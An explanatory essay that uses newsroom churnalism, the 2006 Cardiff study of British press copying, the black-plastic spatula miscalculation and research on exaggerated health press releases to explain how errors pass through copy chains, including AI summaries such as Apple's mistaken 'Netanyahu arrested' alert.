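# Secondhand reporting in newsrooms as a precedent for AI systems that summarize sources

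## How reporters and AI systems come to write about what they have not seen

Much of the news comes from people who did not see what they write about. A reporter who sits through a trial has direct access to it, but a reporter who writes it up from a news agency's account does not, and neither does an AI system that condenses the write-up into one line on a phone. A claim's primary source is the event, document, dataset or witness it first comes from. A secondhand report relies on someone else's account, without direct access to that source. Newspapers have printed such reports for centuries, and editors have developed rules for handling them, which their staff follow with varying success. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now do similar work in enormous volume when they summarize articles, answer questions about the news and draft copy. Reporters have already made many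 of the same kinds of mistakes that these models can make.

One claim from October 2024 was relayed by most of the usual intermediaries. Scientists at Toxic-Free Future, an American environmental advocacy group, and at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam screened 203 black plastic products for bromine, a sign of flame retardants, and then tested the 20 with the highest readings. In the journal *Chemosphere* they estimated that someone using contaminated kitchen utensils might take in 34,700 nanograms a day of decaBDE, a flame retardant that the US Environmental Protection Agency banned in 2021. They compared this with the agency's safe dose for a person weighing 60 kilograms, which they miscalculated as 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000. The safe dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and somebody had dropped a zero when multiplying by 60. According to the figures in Slashdot's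 *Huge Math Error Corrected In Black Plastic Study*, the estimated intake was about a twelfth of the safe dose, while the paper had put it at more than four-fifths.

Organizations write press releases and send them to journalists in the hope of coverage. For this study, Toxic-Free Future issued *First-ever study finds cancer-causing chemicals in black plastic food-contact items*, in which it also urged the federal government and the states to ban such additives. The lead scientists worked for the group, so its press officers could have asked them about any number in the paper.

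For *Black-colored plastic used for kitchen utensils and toys*, CNN's Sandee LaMotte went well beyond the release. She quoted a toxicologist and a professor of pediatrics who had no part in the study, and she got a response from the flame retardant makers' trade group. She could not test a spatula herself, but she could open the paper, and anyone with the paper could redo the multiplication. Her article also appears on the website of KVIA, a local television station, as wire copy, a story that a news agency (here CNN's own wire service) supplies to client outlets. That version leaves out the comparison with the safe dose, so it does not repeat the error, but it gives the daily exposure as 34.7 parts per million. That is a unit of concentration, which cannot express how much of a substance a person swallows in a day. The scientists' figure of 34,700 nanograms equals 34.7 micrograms, and the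 unit changed at some point between the paper and KVIA's page. KVIA's staff could have looked up the paper too, but outlets take finished copy so that they don't have to redo the work.

Whether an AI model could have found the mistake in the safe dose depends on what it was given to read. KVIA's page includes neither the dose nor the calculation, so a model could not have found the mistake from that page alone. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), researchers quickly showed that a model could have caught it in the paper in seconds. The case prompted Steve Newman to start The Black Spatula Project, an open effort to find out how many errors language models can detect in scientific papers and how serious those errors are.

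AI systems have also introduced errors at the last step of a series of reports. On November 21, 2024, the International Criminal Court (2024) announced that its judges had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The New York Times reported the warrant. An Apple feature that condenses several phone alerts into one then turned the newspaper's alert into "Netanyahu arrested", according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The evidence is a screenshot highlighted by a ProPublica journalist, which the BBC could not verify. The judges had the case file, the newspaper had the court's announcement, and the software had a few lines of alert text. As Willison (2024) understands it, a small model running on the phone did the condensing. Apple reportedly switched the summaries off on January 16, 2025, according to the AI Incident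 Database's *Incident 861*. They came back later that year in test versions of Apple's software, with a red warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*.

### Press offices, news agencies and the price of news

A press office works for whoever pays for it. Kevin Moloney reported for regional papers and the Daily Mail in the 1960s before he doubled his pay by moving into corporate public relations. In *News journalism and public relations*, a chapter written with Jackson and McQueen, he recalls that public relations staff patiently cultivated reporters over a long time so that the most important outlets would get the least negative version of an important story. The work also included keeping stories out of the paper altogether, which leaves researchers no published article to count.

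News agencies such as the Associated Press, Reuters and Britain's Press Association gather a story once and supply it to many clients, none of whom could afford to staff every court, parliament and war. Much wire copy is firsthand reporting. But public relations people also send their material to agencies, as Moloney and colleagues point out, and clients then receive it as agency news.

Churnalism is a rude word for publishing press releases or wire copy with little or no reporting or checking of one's own. In *Reporters need to ask what they’re not being told*, the journalism teacher Tony Harcup (2008) describes how he learned it. After a union meeting, an organizer told him that a journalist had a name for what was happening to their trade. Harcup phoned the journalist, Waseem Zakir of BBC Scotland, who explained that reporters used to go out and find stories but now processed what came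 in on the wires, perhaps adding a local quote. Harcup included the word and Zakir's name in a 2004 textbook, but hardly anyone noticed until 2008, when the investigative journalist Nick Davies used the word in *Flat Earth News*, his book about the failings of the British press.

Later accounts of who coined "churnalism" are a small example of how secondhand reporting goes wrong. Popik, in *Churnalism (churn + journalism)*, collected dated uses of the word. Within weeks of the publication of Davies's book, PR Week and an Irish local paper, The Mayo News, had both credited him with inventing it. A Wikipedia entry that Popik reproduces credits Zakir but dates the coinage to 2008, four years after the word appeared in Harcup's textbook. Scholars also made errors. Johnston and Forde (2017), in *Churnalism*, credit Harcup with the coinage while noting that he cites Zakir, whose first name they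 misspell. Popik also found a use from 2001, in a guide for American freelance writers, with no visible connection to any of these people.

Money explains more of this than laziness does. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy called supplied material an "information subsidy", in work that led to a book in 1982. A source who hands over a finished text, with quotations and pictures, pays part of the cost of gathering news, and an outlet will tend to run more of whatever it gets cheaply. The source gains influence without buying an advertisement. In the *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (2024), he credits the phrase to Randall Bartlett, whose work on power he read as a postdoctoral researcher. He traces his interest in subsidies partly to a course on the economics of health, where he learned how manufacturers made expensive medical machines easier to buy. Even when the supplied material is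 true, a subsidy influences which stories run by making some cheaper to report than others.

In *Four rumours and an explanation*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) applied Gandy's idea to British national newspapers after finding extensive use of agency and public relations copy in 2,207 domestic news reports. They attributed this to owners wanting to protect profits while circulation and revenue fell, which left a fairly stable number of journalists to fill many more pages. Harcup objected that the research seemed to lump agency copy together with public relations material. His objection is reasonable, because a company's announcement and an agency reporter's notes from a courtroom have little in common except that the newspaper produced neither.

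Language models now make rewriting a press release almost effortless, and JournalismPakistan's *What is churnalism* warns that machine summaries of official statements can amplify churnalism where no editor checks them. Some kinds of checking have become nearly as easy, as the spatula case showed, but a newsroom can automate the rewriting without doing the checking.

### Three obstacles to checking

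Verification means finding out whether a claim is true, while attribution means telling the reader who made it. LaMotte attributed the exposure estimate to the study's researchers, which was fair to her readers but did not establish that the estimate was right. Three obstacles can keep a writer from verifying a claim, and AI systems overcome some of them much better than others.

Most often, nobody opened the source. A website may block the visitor or require a subscription, or the writer may simply skip it. Apple's alert summaries were designed to be written without opening the source. Current AI agents, meaning language models that can search, open documents and run calculations over many steps, largely overcome this problem when they have access to the source. They also do not get bored by long appendices. By August 2026 they were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and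 reference databases, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026). A paywall or a block on automated visitors still stops them unless the owner lets them in, and they can skip a source as easily as a person can.

A harder case is a source that an agent can read but whose underlying evidence it cannot examine. Anyone can read the *Chemosphere* paper, but readers cannot inspect the sample and instrument the laboratory used to measure the flame retardant in a sushi tray. An agent can recompute the safe dose, look for figures that do not fit together and compare the results with other studies. These checks can show that the paper contradicts itself. If the paper is consistent but wrong, the agent needs someone to retest the tray.

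Journalists who cannot reach the origin of a claim usually look for another source. The two-source rule requires at least two independent sources before a contested claim is published. Sources are independent only if they gathered their information separately, so that neither derives from the other or from a shared origin. Someone who read about the 2024 findings at CNN, on KVIA's site and in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which also ran an article with Megan Liu of Toxic-Free Future, had seen three outlets but only one study. CNN's article and KVIA's copy of it belong to a copy chain, a set of reports that all derive from one earlier report. To notice this, a reader needs provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on. KVIA's page has a credit to the CNN wire at the foot. Many pages have no such credit, so an agent with a search tool can find twenty articles that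 agree without learning that they are all copies of one report.

The third obstacle is that the event is over, so nobody can observe it. No search will recover the moment when Zakir first said "churnalism". Harcup's textbook proves that the word existed by 2004, but the only source for the rest is Zakir's memory. Reporters and agents can only reason from what the event left behind (recordings, photographs, documents, recollections). An agent can at most go through more of this material faster.

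### Faithful, grounded and true

A summary is faithful if it reports only what is in its source, even if the source is wrong. If a model had summarized the *Chemosphere* paper on the day it came out and reported that daily exposure came close to the safe limit, the summary would have been faithful but false, because the paper itself was wrong. A summary that put the exposure at a twelfth of the limit without mentioning the correction would have been true, but an editor comparing it with the paper would have marked it as unfaithful. The summary "Netanyahu arrested" was a hallucination, because it was neither true nor supported by the newspaper's report.

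The word "grounded" similarly has two meanings. In machine learning, an answer is usually called grounded when a text that the model received supports it, which people test by comparing the answer with the text. When an editor asks for the grounds of a story, the reporter should be able to say that they were there, have the document, or called someone who confirmed it. An assistant that reads KVIA's page and tells a user that people take in 34.7 parts per million of decaBDE a day has given a well-grounded answer in the engineer's sense, but to an editor it has only passed on someone else's claim. The engineer's test is still worth running, since it would have stopped Apple's alert, but it can't check whether the text itself is true.

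### Four ways a report goes wrong

An inherited error is a mistake in a source that the writer copies accurately. Any reporter who repeated the study's comparison with the safe dose inherited one. Checking the article against its source cannot expose such an error, because the two agree. Someone has to redo the calculation or know from another source that it is wrong.

The comparison does work for errors that the writer introduces while rewriting. Apple's alert is an example, and the unit in the CNN copy probably is too. Another appeared in coverage of the correction, when Nature reported that the mistake had made the chemical seem to exceed the safe limit. Even with the mistake, the figure for the chemical was 34,700, below the limit of 42,000.

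An account can mislead by omission even when every word in it is accurate. It may lose an attribution, as when Zakir's name dropped out of the history of his own word. It may also lose a caveat. The finding that 70 percent of the samples contained decaBDE covers only 20 of 203 products, which the scientists chose because they had the most bromine. LaMotte explained this selection, but far below the percentage. A summarizer that works from the top of the article would keep the number and lose the explanation.

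Framing is the choice of emphasis and wording that influences how people read the same facts. In the *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr*, Gandy recalls comparing how newspapers in different cities covered a story in which nurses held doctors responsible for patients' deaths. The headlines and opening paragraphs were softer where households spent a larger share of their budgets on health care. Those papers chose their own emphasis, whereas in inherited framing reporters take it from their source material. Toxic-Free Future's release was about cancer-causing chemicals in the kitchen and the need for a ban. CNN's article opened on "alarming levels" of toxic chemicals, and the Atlanta paper quoted Liu's hope that governments and retailers would act.

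After the correction, the scientists maintained that the error did not affect their overall conclusion, in a statement that appears in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*. That is fair as far as contamination goes, because the chemicals were in the plastic whatever the safe dose. But the alarm about cooking with it had relied on the safe dose, and according to their own correction, quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *Black kitchen utensils contain banned flame retardants, study finds*, the estimated intake is an order of magnitude below the limit. A faithful summary of the press release would have repeated the alarm along with the facts, and checking the summary against the release would have revealed no discrepancy.

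## How much British news was copied: the Cardiff study of 2006

Nick Davies arranged the study in which Lewis and colleagues found evidence that British newspapers relied on supplied copy. He wanted numbers as well as anecdotes for his book *Flat Earth News*, so he raised money from a Rowntree charity and gave it to the journalism department at Cardiff University, as he recounts in *Churnalism has taken the place of what we should be doing*, an extract from the book. The department published its full report on February 1, 2008, according to *‘Churnalism’ or journalism* (Stabe, 2008).

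For that report, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues chose outlets where they expected the least copying. They studied four quality newspapers (The Guardian, The Independent, The Times and The Daily Telegraph), the mid-market Daily Mail, the evening news on the BBC and ITV, and two BBC radio programs, *Today* and *The World at One*. They collected every domestic news item from one week in late March 2006 and another in late April. That gave them 2,207 newspaper items, a quarter of them news-in-brief paragraphs, and 402 broadcast items.

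They then traced each item by hand, looking for a press release, an agency story or another outlet's report with the same facts and quotations, and judged how much of the item came from it. The Guardian's newsdesk helped them collect what had come in during those weeks. Where the origin was still unclear, they interviewed reporters, according to Davies. Public relations work often leaves nothing to match an item against, so the counts for it are minimums. The publicist Mark Borkowski, for example, told the researchers that he had promoted a television presenter's comeback by placing a few interviews and passing selected remarks to journalists he knew.

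| How much of the item came from press releases, agencies or other media | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 38% | 21% |
| Most of it | 22% | 13% |
| Part of it, mixed with other information | 13% | 25% |
| A little, with most from elsewhere | 7% | 20% |
| None | 12% | 18% |
| Unclear | 8% | 3% |

The top two rows add up to 60 percent of newspaper stories and 34 percent of broadcast ones. Nearly half of newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from agencies and other media (the report's table adds up to 49 percent, but its summary gives 47), while 19 percent came wholly or mainly from public relations material. Some stories belong to both groups.

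Readers could hardly have known how much of the news was copied, because the newspapers credited 1 percent of their stories to an agency and 72 percent to a named reporter. A section editor at a national daily told the researchers that the paper would often paste in a Press Association story and "re-nose it a bit to mask where it's come from". Davies thought this rewriting wasted reporters' time. In Press Gazette's *Davies turns his fire at PA*, he suggests that newspapers run agency copy openly and free their reporters for other work.

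Of 259 stories that seemed to come wholly from public relations material, 47 percent closely matched agency copy, which suggests that many releases reached newspapers through the agencies. A reporter who receives a release this way can easily mistake it for news that another journalist has checked. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Flat Earth News*, the BBC's guidelines allowed its staff to treat the Press Association as a confirmed single source. The agency, now called PA Media, has told the press regulator that customers expect to use its stories without further checks. Yet Jonathan Grun, its editor at the time of the book, described its job as "attributable journalism", meaning an accurate account of what somebody has to say. The agency was vouching that people had made the statements it reported, and its clients could treat that as verification that the statements were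 true.

The researchers also looked at 112 newspaper stories that rested on specific factual claims. They found no corroboration in 70 percent of them, brief corroboration in 18 percent and thorough corroboration in 12 percent. They could count only corroboration that appeared in print, and a reporter who phones someone to confirm a claim may not mention the call. When they surveyed 42 journalists, 34 thought that reporters checked public relations material always or more often than not. Journalists may overstate how often reporters check, but reporters had probably checked some of the claims that showed no corroboration in print.

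### How 60 percent became 80, and then 88

Davies's best-known figure is that 80 percent of the stories contained secondhand material. He got it by adding the 60 percent to the next two rows of the table, so it is accurate as long as it is quoted with the words "wholly, mainly or partially". But it includes some good reporting. John Carvel and Riazat Butt of The Guardian interviewed representatives of a large number of hospital trusts for an article about job cuts in the health service, and also used a few facts from agency copy and the BBC's website. The Cardiff researchers cited the article as an example of thorough work, and it seems to fall within the 80 percent. The London Review of Books applied the word churnalism to everything outside the independent 12 percent, which comes to 88 percent and includes the stories whose origin the researchers could not determine.

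Davies reported two other numbers less accurately. He wrote that 54 percent of stories contained "clear signs of PR input" and called the figure conservative. The figure the researchers called conservative was 41 percent, the share of stories in which they had verified public relations material. The other 13 percent looked like publicity, but the researchers had found no source for them. Davies also wrote that only 12 percent of the facts in the stories showed evidence of proper checking. That figure is a share of the 112 stories with specific factual claims, or about 13 stories.

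The date was also wrong in Ponsford's *Journalism or 'churnalism'* (2008). Davies had placed the two sample weeks in "last year", which was presumably right when he wrote the passage, but Ponsford used the same words in January 2008, when they meant 2007.

### More pages, much the same staff

To explain the copying, the researchers measured how much journalists had to produce. They counted the pages of six national dailies, converted them to broadsheet size and subtracted the advertisements. The average rose from 14.6 editorial pages an issue in 1985 to 41 in 2006. Average editorial staff per newspaper company was 786 in 1985 and 741 in 2004. The researchers concluded that each journalist had to fill about three times as much space, and Davies inferred that reporters had a third of the time to find and check a story.

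The page count is much firmer than the staff count. Companies did not all disclose their editorial numbers every year, and the average swings from 427 in 1987 to 947 in 1990, which says more about the gaps in the records than about hiring. (The page count has a slip too. The Sun in 1995 supposedly had 19.3 pages, 13.7 of them advertisements, which cannot leave 12.5. The averages for 1985 and 2006 do not depend on it.)

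Monck (2008), in *Arguing against Nick Davies*, objected that the calculation ignored freelances, bought-in copy, and the databases, computers and mobile phones that had made reporting quicker. His point about bought-in copy is the most damaging to Davies's version. If agencies supplied much of the text on the extra pages, those pages took little staff time, so dividing pages by journalists does not show how long journalists spent on their own stories.

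Journalists' accounts support the workload explanation better than the division does. The 42 journalists surveyed wrote an average of 4.5 stories a day. Thirty believed that journalists were producing more than they had a decade earlier, and two-thirds thought that checking had declined. One thought it had increased, thanks to the internet. Alan Jones, the Press Association's industry correspondent, said he wrote about ten stories a day, compared with no more than three when he joined 25 years before, and usually spent no more than an hour on each. The group is small, and people tend to remember the past as better than it was. Still, rushed work at the agency matters more than rushed work at any one newspaper, because all the national papers take the agency's copy.

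These findings don't show that copying had increased, because the researchers traced the origins of stories only for 2006. Monck quotes the historian Michael Schudson on the American press of around 1920, when journalists were already telling one another that press agents had inspired 50 or 60 percent of the stories even in The New York Times.

### The wrong year for £15.8 billion

The researchers followed a few stories from press release to newspaper. One was about tax credits, which the British government paid to families with children and to people on low incomes. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, made provisional payments during the year and worked out the correct amount after it ended, so it often paid too much and asked for the money back.

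On Monday, April 24, 2006, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of members of Parliament that examines government spending, issued a press release for publication the next day. Its sentences on tax credits switched between years. The committee wrote that the tax authority had paid £15.8 billion in tax credits in 2004–05. In 2003–04 the authority had overpaid about £2.2 billion to some 1.9 million families, and it estimated that overpayments for 2004–05 would be similar.

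Andrew Woodcock wrote in his Press Association story that the authority had paid around £15.8 billion to five million families in 2003–04 and a similar amount the following year. He had dated the total a year too early, and Lewis and colleagues suggest he may have read the release in a hurry. The Express repeated the mistake the next day. The researchers mention no other paper that did, but the Birmingham Post printed the agency's sentence word for word.

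The £15.8 billion belongs to 2004–05, according to the National Audit Office's *Comptroller and Auditor General's Standard Report on the Accounts* for that year. The next year's edition (2006) gives £17.3 billion for 2005–06. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Second Report* puts the cost of the first three years at some £47 billion, which leaves about £14 billion for 2003–04. The agency was therefore out by nearly £2 billion.

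The change in Woodcock's next sentence probably misled more people. He wrote that around £2.2 billion "was overpaid" in each year, when the figure for the second year was only an estimate. A quotation from the committee's chairman further down kept the word "probably", but the Mail and the Express ran headlines about a £2.2 billion fiasco. By that summer the tax authority's estimate for 2004–05 had fallen to £1.8 billion, according to the National Audit Office. The Cardiff researchers noticed the wrong year but not that Woodcock had stated an estimate as fact, and they introduced their own account of the case with £2.2 billion in overpayments for 2004–05.

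They also assumed that the agency's "five million families" was a mistake, because the tax authority had spoken of around six million. That looks unfair to Woodcock. Public Finance's *Tax credit reforms will cut errors* (2006) assigns the £15.8 billion to the right year and also gives five million families. The official average for the following year was 5.3 million.

Most of the newspapers added little. The researchers estimated that about 95 percent of the Mail's article matched the agency's text. Its one new fact was that the money would have paid for 40,000 nurses. The Mail reported that nearly two million families had suffered, while the Express reported hundreds of thousands. Both figures were in the agency's story. David Hencke of The Guardian used some of the same releases but wrote about the compensation the government had obtained from EDS, the software company involved. *The World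 at One* spent more than 12 minutes on the subject and interviewed a claimant, an outside expert and several politicians.

The Express had copied its error about the year, so an editor or a language model would have needed the committee's release to find it.

### One reporter opened the fish study

In March 2006 the British Medical Journal published a review of 89 studies of omega 3, the fats in oily fish. The reviewers found no clear evidence that these fats reduced deaths, heart disease, cancer or strokes. The journal's press officers sent out a summary with enough detail for a news story, links to the abstract and early access to the full article. The British Heart Foundation, a charity, responded with a press release telling people not to stop eating fish.

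The Press Association built its story from the two releases. Mercury, a service that distributes copy from regional agencies, reworded the first release. The Mail printed a version of Mercury's copy across half a page under the byline "Daily Mail Reporter", and the Mirror, the Sun and the Express ran short anonymous items that also relied on Mercury. The Independent put the story on its front page and added a lot of its own background, but took its quotations from the heart charity's release. *Today* interviewed the lead researcher, Lee Hooper.

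Of the newspaper reporters, only Nigel Hawkes of The Times appears to have used the journal article, which was available to anyone on the journal's mailing list. About half of his 665 words came from the article, including details of the earlier studies and further quotations from the reviewers.

Hawkes had opened the source in March, but in April he wrote about a league table of heart surgeons almost entirely from a release by the Healthcare Commission, a public body. He also gave the researchers their bleakest quotation, that journalists were "churning" stories and that almost everything was "recycled from another source". He had the same skills and the same employer in both months, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. Perhaps it depended on how much time he had or how much work the story seemed to need.

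The Cardiff researchers also made a mistake when they summarized the heart charity's press release. The release passed on official advice to eat "no more than four portions" of oily fish a week, but their summary said that people should eat four.

### How far to trust the count

A newspaper story can match agency copy without being copied from it, because both reporters may have used the same press release or written down the same words in the same courtroom. Lewis and colleagues admit this but think it unlikely to explain much of the overlap, since most journalists look at agency copy before they write. The distinction hardly matters for press releases, where the story is secondhand either way, but it matters more for trials. One of their examples of an article without added context was a Guardian report of a murder trial. All the facts and quotations in the report had appeared on the wires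 the day before, but the overlap alone cannot show whether the Guardian's reporter was in court.

The researchers also had to judge how much of each story came from a source, and they sometimes judged harshly. They said a Times story about a bomb disposal officer who received the George Cross, a medal for bravery, repeated a Ministry of Defence release almost verbatim. Monck printed the two openings side by side, and they share the basic facts but little of the wording. The release began with the award and how many servicemen had received it. The Times began with the explosion that tore off the officer's leg, and soon reported him recalling that he could have given in to death.

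Supplied material can be true and worth printing. The researchers judged that 86 percent of the newspaper stories had clear news value, with or without public relations behind them, and that 12 percent seemed to have been printed only because of public relations. Monck adds that more than half of the public relations material in the newspapers came from government, public bodies, charities and campaign groups. He asks whether anyone really wants police officers and doctors to give separate interviews to dozens of outlets. But the Press Association sometimes wrote up plain marketing. When the insurer Friends Provident commissioned research that compared families with grown children at home to ant hills, the agency took every quotation and all but one fact from the company's two releases. The insurer's head of pensions marketing used the story to argue for a new kind of shared pension.

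The agency defended itself in Press Gazette's *Press Association hits back at Nick Davies’ claims* (2008), saying that its written instructions warned staff not to become "a spoon-fed press release journalist" and that judging all its output by the failures was unfair. It has since done more checking of its own. PA Media (2024) reports that a project for that year's general election trained almost 400 journalists in digital verification and produced 112 fact checks. The fact checks are still a small addition to a service that sends out news all day.

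The same reply revealed a worse problem with the Cardiff report. In one section, the researchers had compared ten stories that contained public relations material and reached the national press with ten that seemed free of it and had run only in alternative media. But the Press Association had sent out six of the second ten on its wire, and four of those six contained public relations material. Cardiff withdrew the section, and Justin Lewis, the lead researcher, conceded that it had always been the "least robust". The main count did not depend on that section, but the researchers had missed agency stories, so some of the 12 percent they classed as independent may also have had a supplied source.

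Press Gazette's *‘Churnalism’ study claims news mainly PR and wire copy* reports that Julian Coman, news editor of The Independent, said the researchers must have hit some exceptional weeks. That is possible, since the study covered only two weeks. The share of stories that came wholly or mainly from supplied material ranged from 69 percent at The Times to 52 percent at The Guardian. Davies wrote for The Guardian and its newsdesk had helped with the research, which looks awkward. But the newsdesk's help is unlikely to explain the paper's lower figure, because a collection of the material The Guardian received should have made its own stories the easiest to match.

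### Counts from the Netherlands and the United States

Later researchers used software to do the matching, which let them cover far more than two weeks. For *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018) compared all 119,452 items that the Dutch news agency ANP sent out in 2014 with 247,161 articles from three national newspapers, their websites and Nu.nl, a news site with no print edition. Their program reduced each text to its distinctive words and measured how closely an article resembled an agency item. Agency copy had prompted up to 75 percent of online articles, and much of the online news repeated it word for word.

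The Dutch figure of 75 percent is not directly comparable to Cardiff's 49 percent, because Boumans and colleagues counted articles that began with an agency item even if a reporter then rewrote them heavily. They measured verbatim copying separately. They also chose a country where one agency had almost the whole market after its main rival closed in 2013. But they did not have to rely on bylines, which they call a notoriously inaccurate guide to where copy comes from, and they used a whole year of articles, so the objection about exceptional weeks does not apply.

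In *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers*, another Dutch team, Welbers and colleagues, made the comparison over time that the Cardiff researchers could not. They measured ANP's influence on political news in 1996, 2008 and 2013. It had increased only slightly in print, but online newspapers depended heavily on the agency and closely resembled one another as a result. The print finding counts against Davies's picture of a printed press that used to gather its own news and then stopped, at least for Dutch political news. The online finding matters for AI systems that search the web, because free online articles are the easiest for them to read and, on this evidence, the most likely to share an origin.

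Attribution was better in the United States than in the British newspapers. In *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, Horne and Adalı (2018) searched for nearly word-for-word copies among more than 54,000 articles published by 92 mostly American sites between April and July 2017. The Associated Press was among the most copied sources. Most copies either cited the original outlet or carried the same author's name. However, 58 percent of the copies had a different headline, and fringe sites often changed the headline's emotional tone. A program that compared only the body text would treat the original and the copy as the same article, although readers who saw only the headlines might get different impressions.

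The newest British evidence is a Press Gazette investigation, reported by Waugh (2026) in *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation*. It found 1,000 articles in the British press that quoted or credited 50 experts who were fake, nonexistent or enhanced with AI. This is a count of known cases, so it cannot be compared with Cardiff's percentages. The two main public relations trade bodies responded by asking journalists to check their sources and the credentials of the public relations people they deal with.

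## Exaggerated health claims in press releases, news stories and AI summaries

The 2006 Cardiff study measured how much of the news came from supplied text, but not how copying affected its accuracy. Health research suits that question because the primary source is usually a published paper, which anyone can compare with the press release and the newspaper story. Andy Williams, who worked on the 2006 report, and a group of psychologists at the same university later made this comparison.

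In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British research universities issued in 2011 about published studies relevant to human health. They found the paper behind each release and 668 related print and online news stories. Some releases led to ten stories, but many led to none. Examining one release with its paper and stories took three to four hours.

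The researchers compared releases and stories with the original paper and looked for three kinds of exaggeration. A release or story might give more direct advice than the paper did, apply results from mice, cells or simulations to people, or claim that one thing causes another when the evidence was only correlational. Evidence is correlational when scientists observe two things occurring together without intervening. If wine drinkers get more cancer, the wine may be responsible, but people who are ill may also drink more, or wine drinkers may share another harmful habit.

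For causal wording the researchers used a seven-point scale. The lowest point is for texts that make no statement about how the two things are related, and the next is for an explicit statement that they are unrelated. One sentence about wine illustrates the remaining five, from weakest to strongest:

- "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates"
- "drinking wine linked to cancer risk"
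- "drinking wine might increase cancer risk"
- "drinking wine can increase cancer risk"
- "drinking wine increases cancer risk"

A subeditor who cuts "might" to make a headline fit raises the claim by two points. The study counted any claim above the paper's own level as exaggeration, a stricter standard than most readers would apply. Later research by some of the same group found that readers do not rank "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase" in a consistent order, but they do recognize "can increase" and "increases" as stronger.

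### How much of the exaggeration was already in the release

Each of the three kinds of exaggeration appeared in a third or more of the 2011 releases, and news stories mostly followed the releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015.

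| Exaggeration compared with the paper | Year of release | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Stronger causal claim | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
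| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Sumner and colleagues also gave these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the share of cases where it happened divided by the share where it didn't. For causal claims in 2011, the odds of an exaggerated story were 81 to 19 after an exaggerated release and 18 to 82 otherwise. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20, but the share of stories that exaggerated was four and a half times as high (81 percent against 18 percent), not 20 times.

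Multiplying the percentages by the number of stories gives a rough estimate that about seven in ten stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a release that already had one. In the rest, reporters or their editors must have added the exaggeration or taken it from another source, such as a second release from the journal. Scientists share the blame for exaggerated releases with press officers, because they usually help to draft a release and have to approve it. When the researchers surveyed scientists, a surprising number admitted that their own releases had exaggerated.

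The later sample almost exactly replicated the results for causal claims, but not those for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was faulty. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible reporter may warn readers not to eat too much, but the coders had to count that warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper. Animal results were described as human ones less often in the later sample because, from 2014, most of these universities signed an agreement to mention animal research in their press releases. Researchers and press officers said that they had sometimes left out the animals to avoid revealing where the laboratories were.

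These figures don't prove that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated stories, and claiming they do would be the kind of overstatement the researchers measured with their seven-point scale. A press officer and a reporter might each overstate a striking paper, even if the reporter never saw the release. The scientist might also have made the same exaggerated claim to both of them on the phone. Still, other evidence makes the causal explanation likely. Reporters do work from releases, and in the oily fish story of 2006 only one newspaper reporter seems to have gone beyond the release to the journal article.

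The same caution applies to a hopeful result. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, shortly after the widely publicized study of the 2011 releases came out. The share that overstated correlational evidence fell from 28 to 13 percent, counting only "can cause" and outright causal wording as overstatement. By a similar definition, the 2011 figure was 19 percent, so 2014 may simply have been a bad year.

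They also found that about 40 percent of the 168 correlational papers they examined made causal claims themselves. If a press officer copied such a claim word for word, none of these studies would count it as exaggeration. The percentages in the table therefore measure only the exaggeration that people added after publication, not any that was already in the papers.

### A trial with press releases as the participants

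The usual way to find out whether one thing causes another is to assign it at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, persuaded nine British press offices at universities, journals and funders to send them health releases shortly before publication. They ended up with 312, which a random number generator had assigned to four groups:

- For 64 releases, the researchers suggested changes to match the headline and main claims to the evidence. Correlational studies got "may" or "is associated with", and experiments got direct causal wording.
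- For 79, they suggested a sentence on whether this kind of study can establish cause and effect. For a correlational study this was a caveat.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For the remaining 89, they suggested a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories, and the assessors did not know which group each story belonged to.

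They analyzed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every release in its randomly assigned group, even if the press office ignored the suggestions, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the suggestions. By this method, 56 percent of news headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had tried to align the release with it, compared with 52 percent when they had not. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62 and 60 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

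An as-treated analysis groups the releases by what journalists actually received. When the release's headline matched the evidence, 60 percent of news headlines did too, compared with 32 percent when it did not. For main claims, the figures were 67 and 39 percent. These differences are much larger, but the comparison is observational because press offices' decisions determined which group each release fell into. Offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways, such as the subjects they cover or the reporters they deal with.

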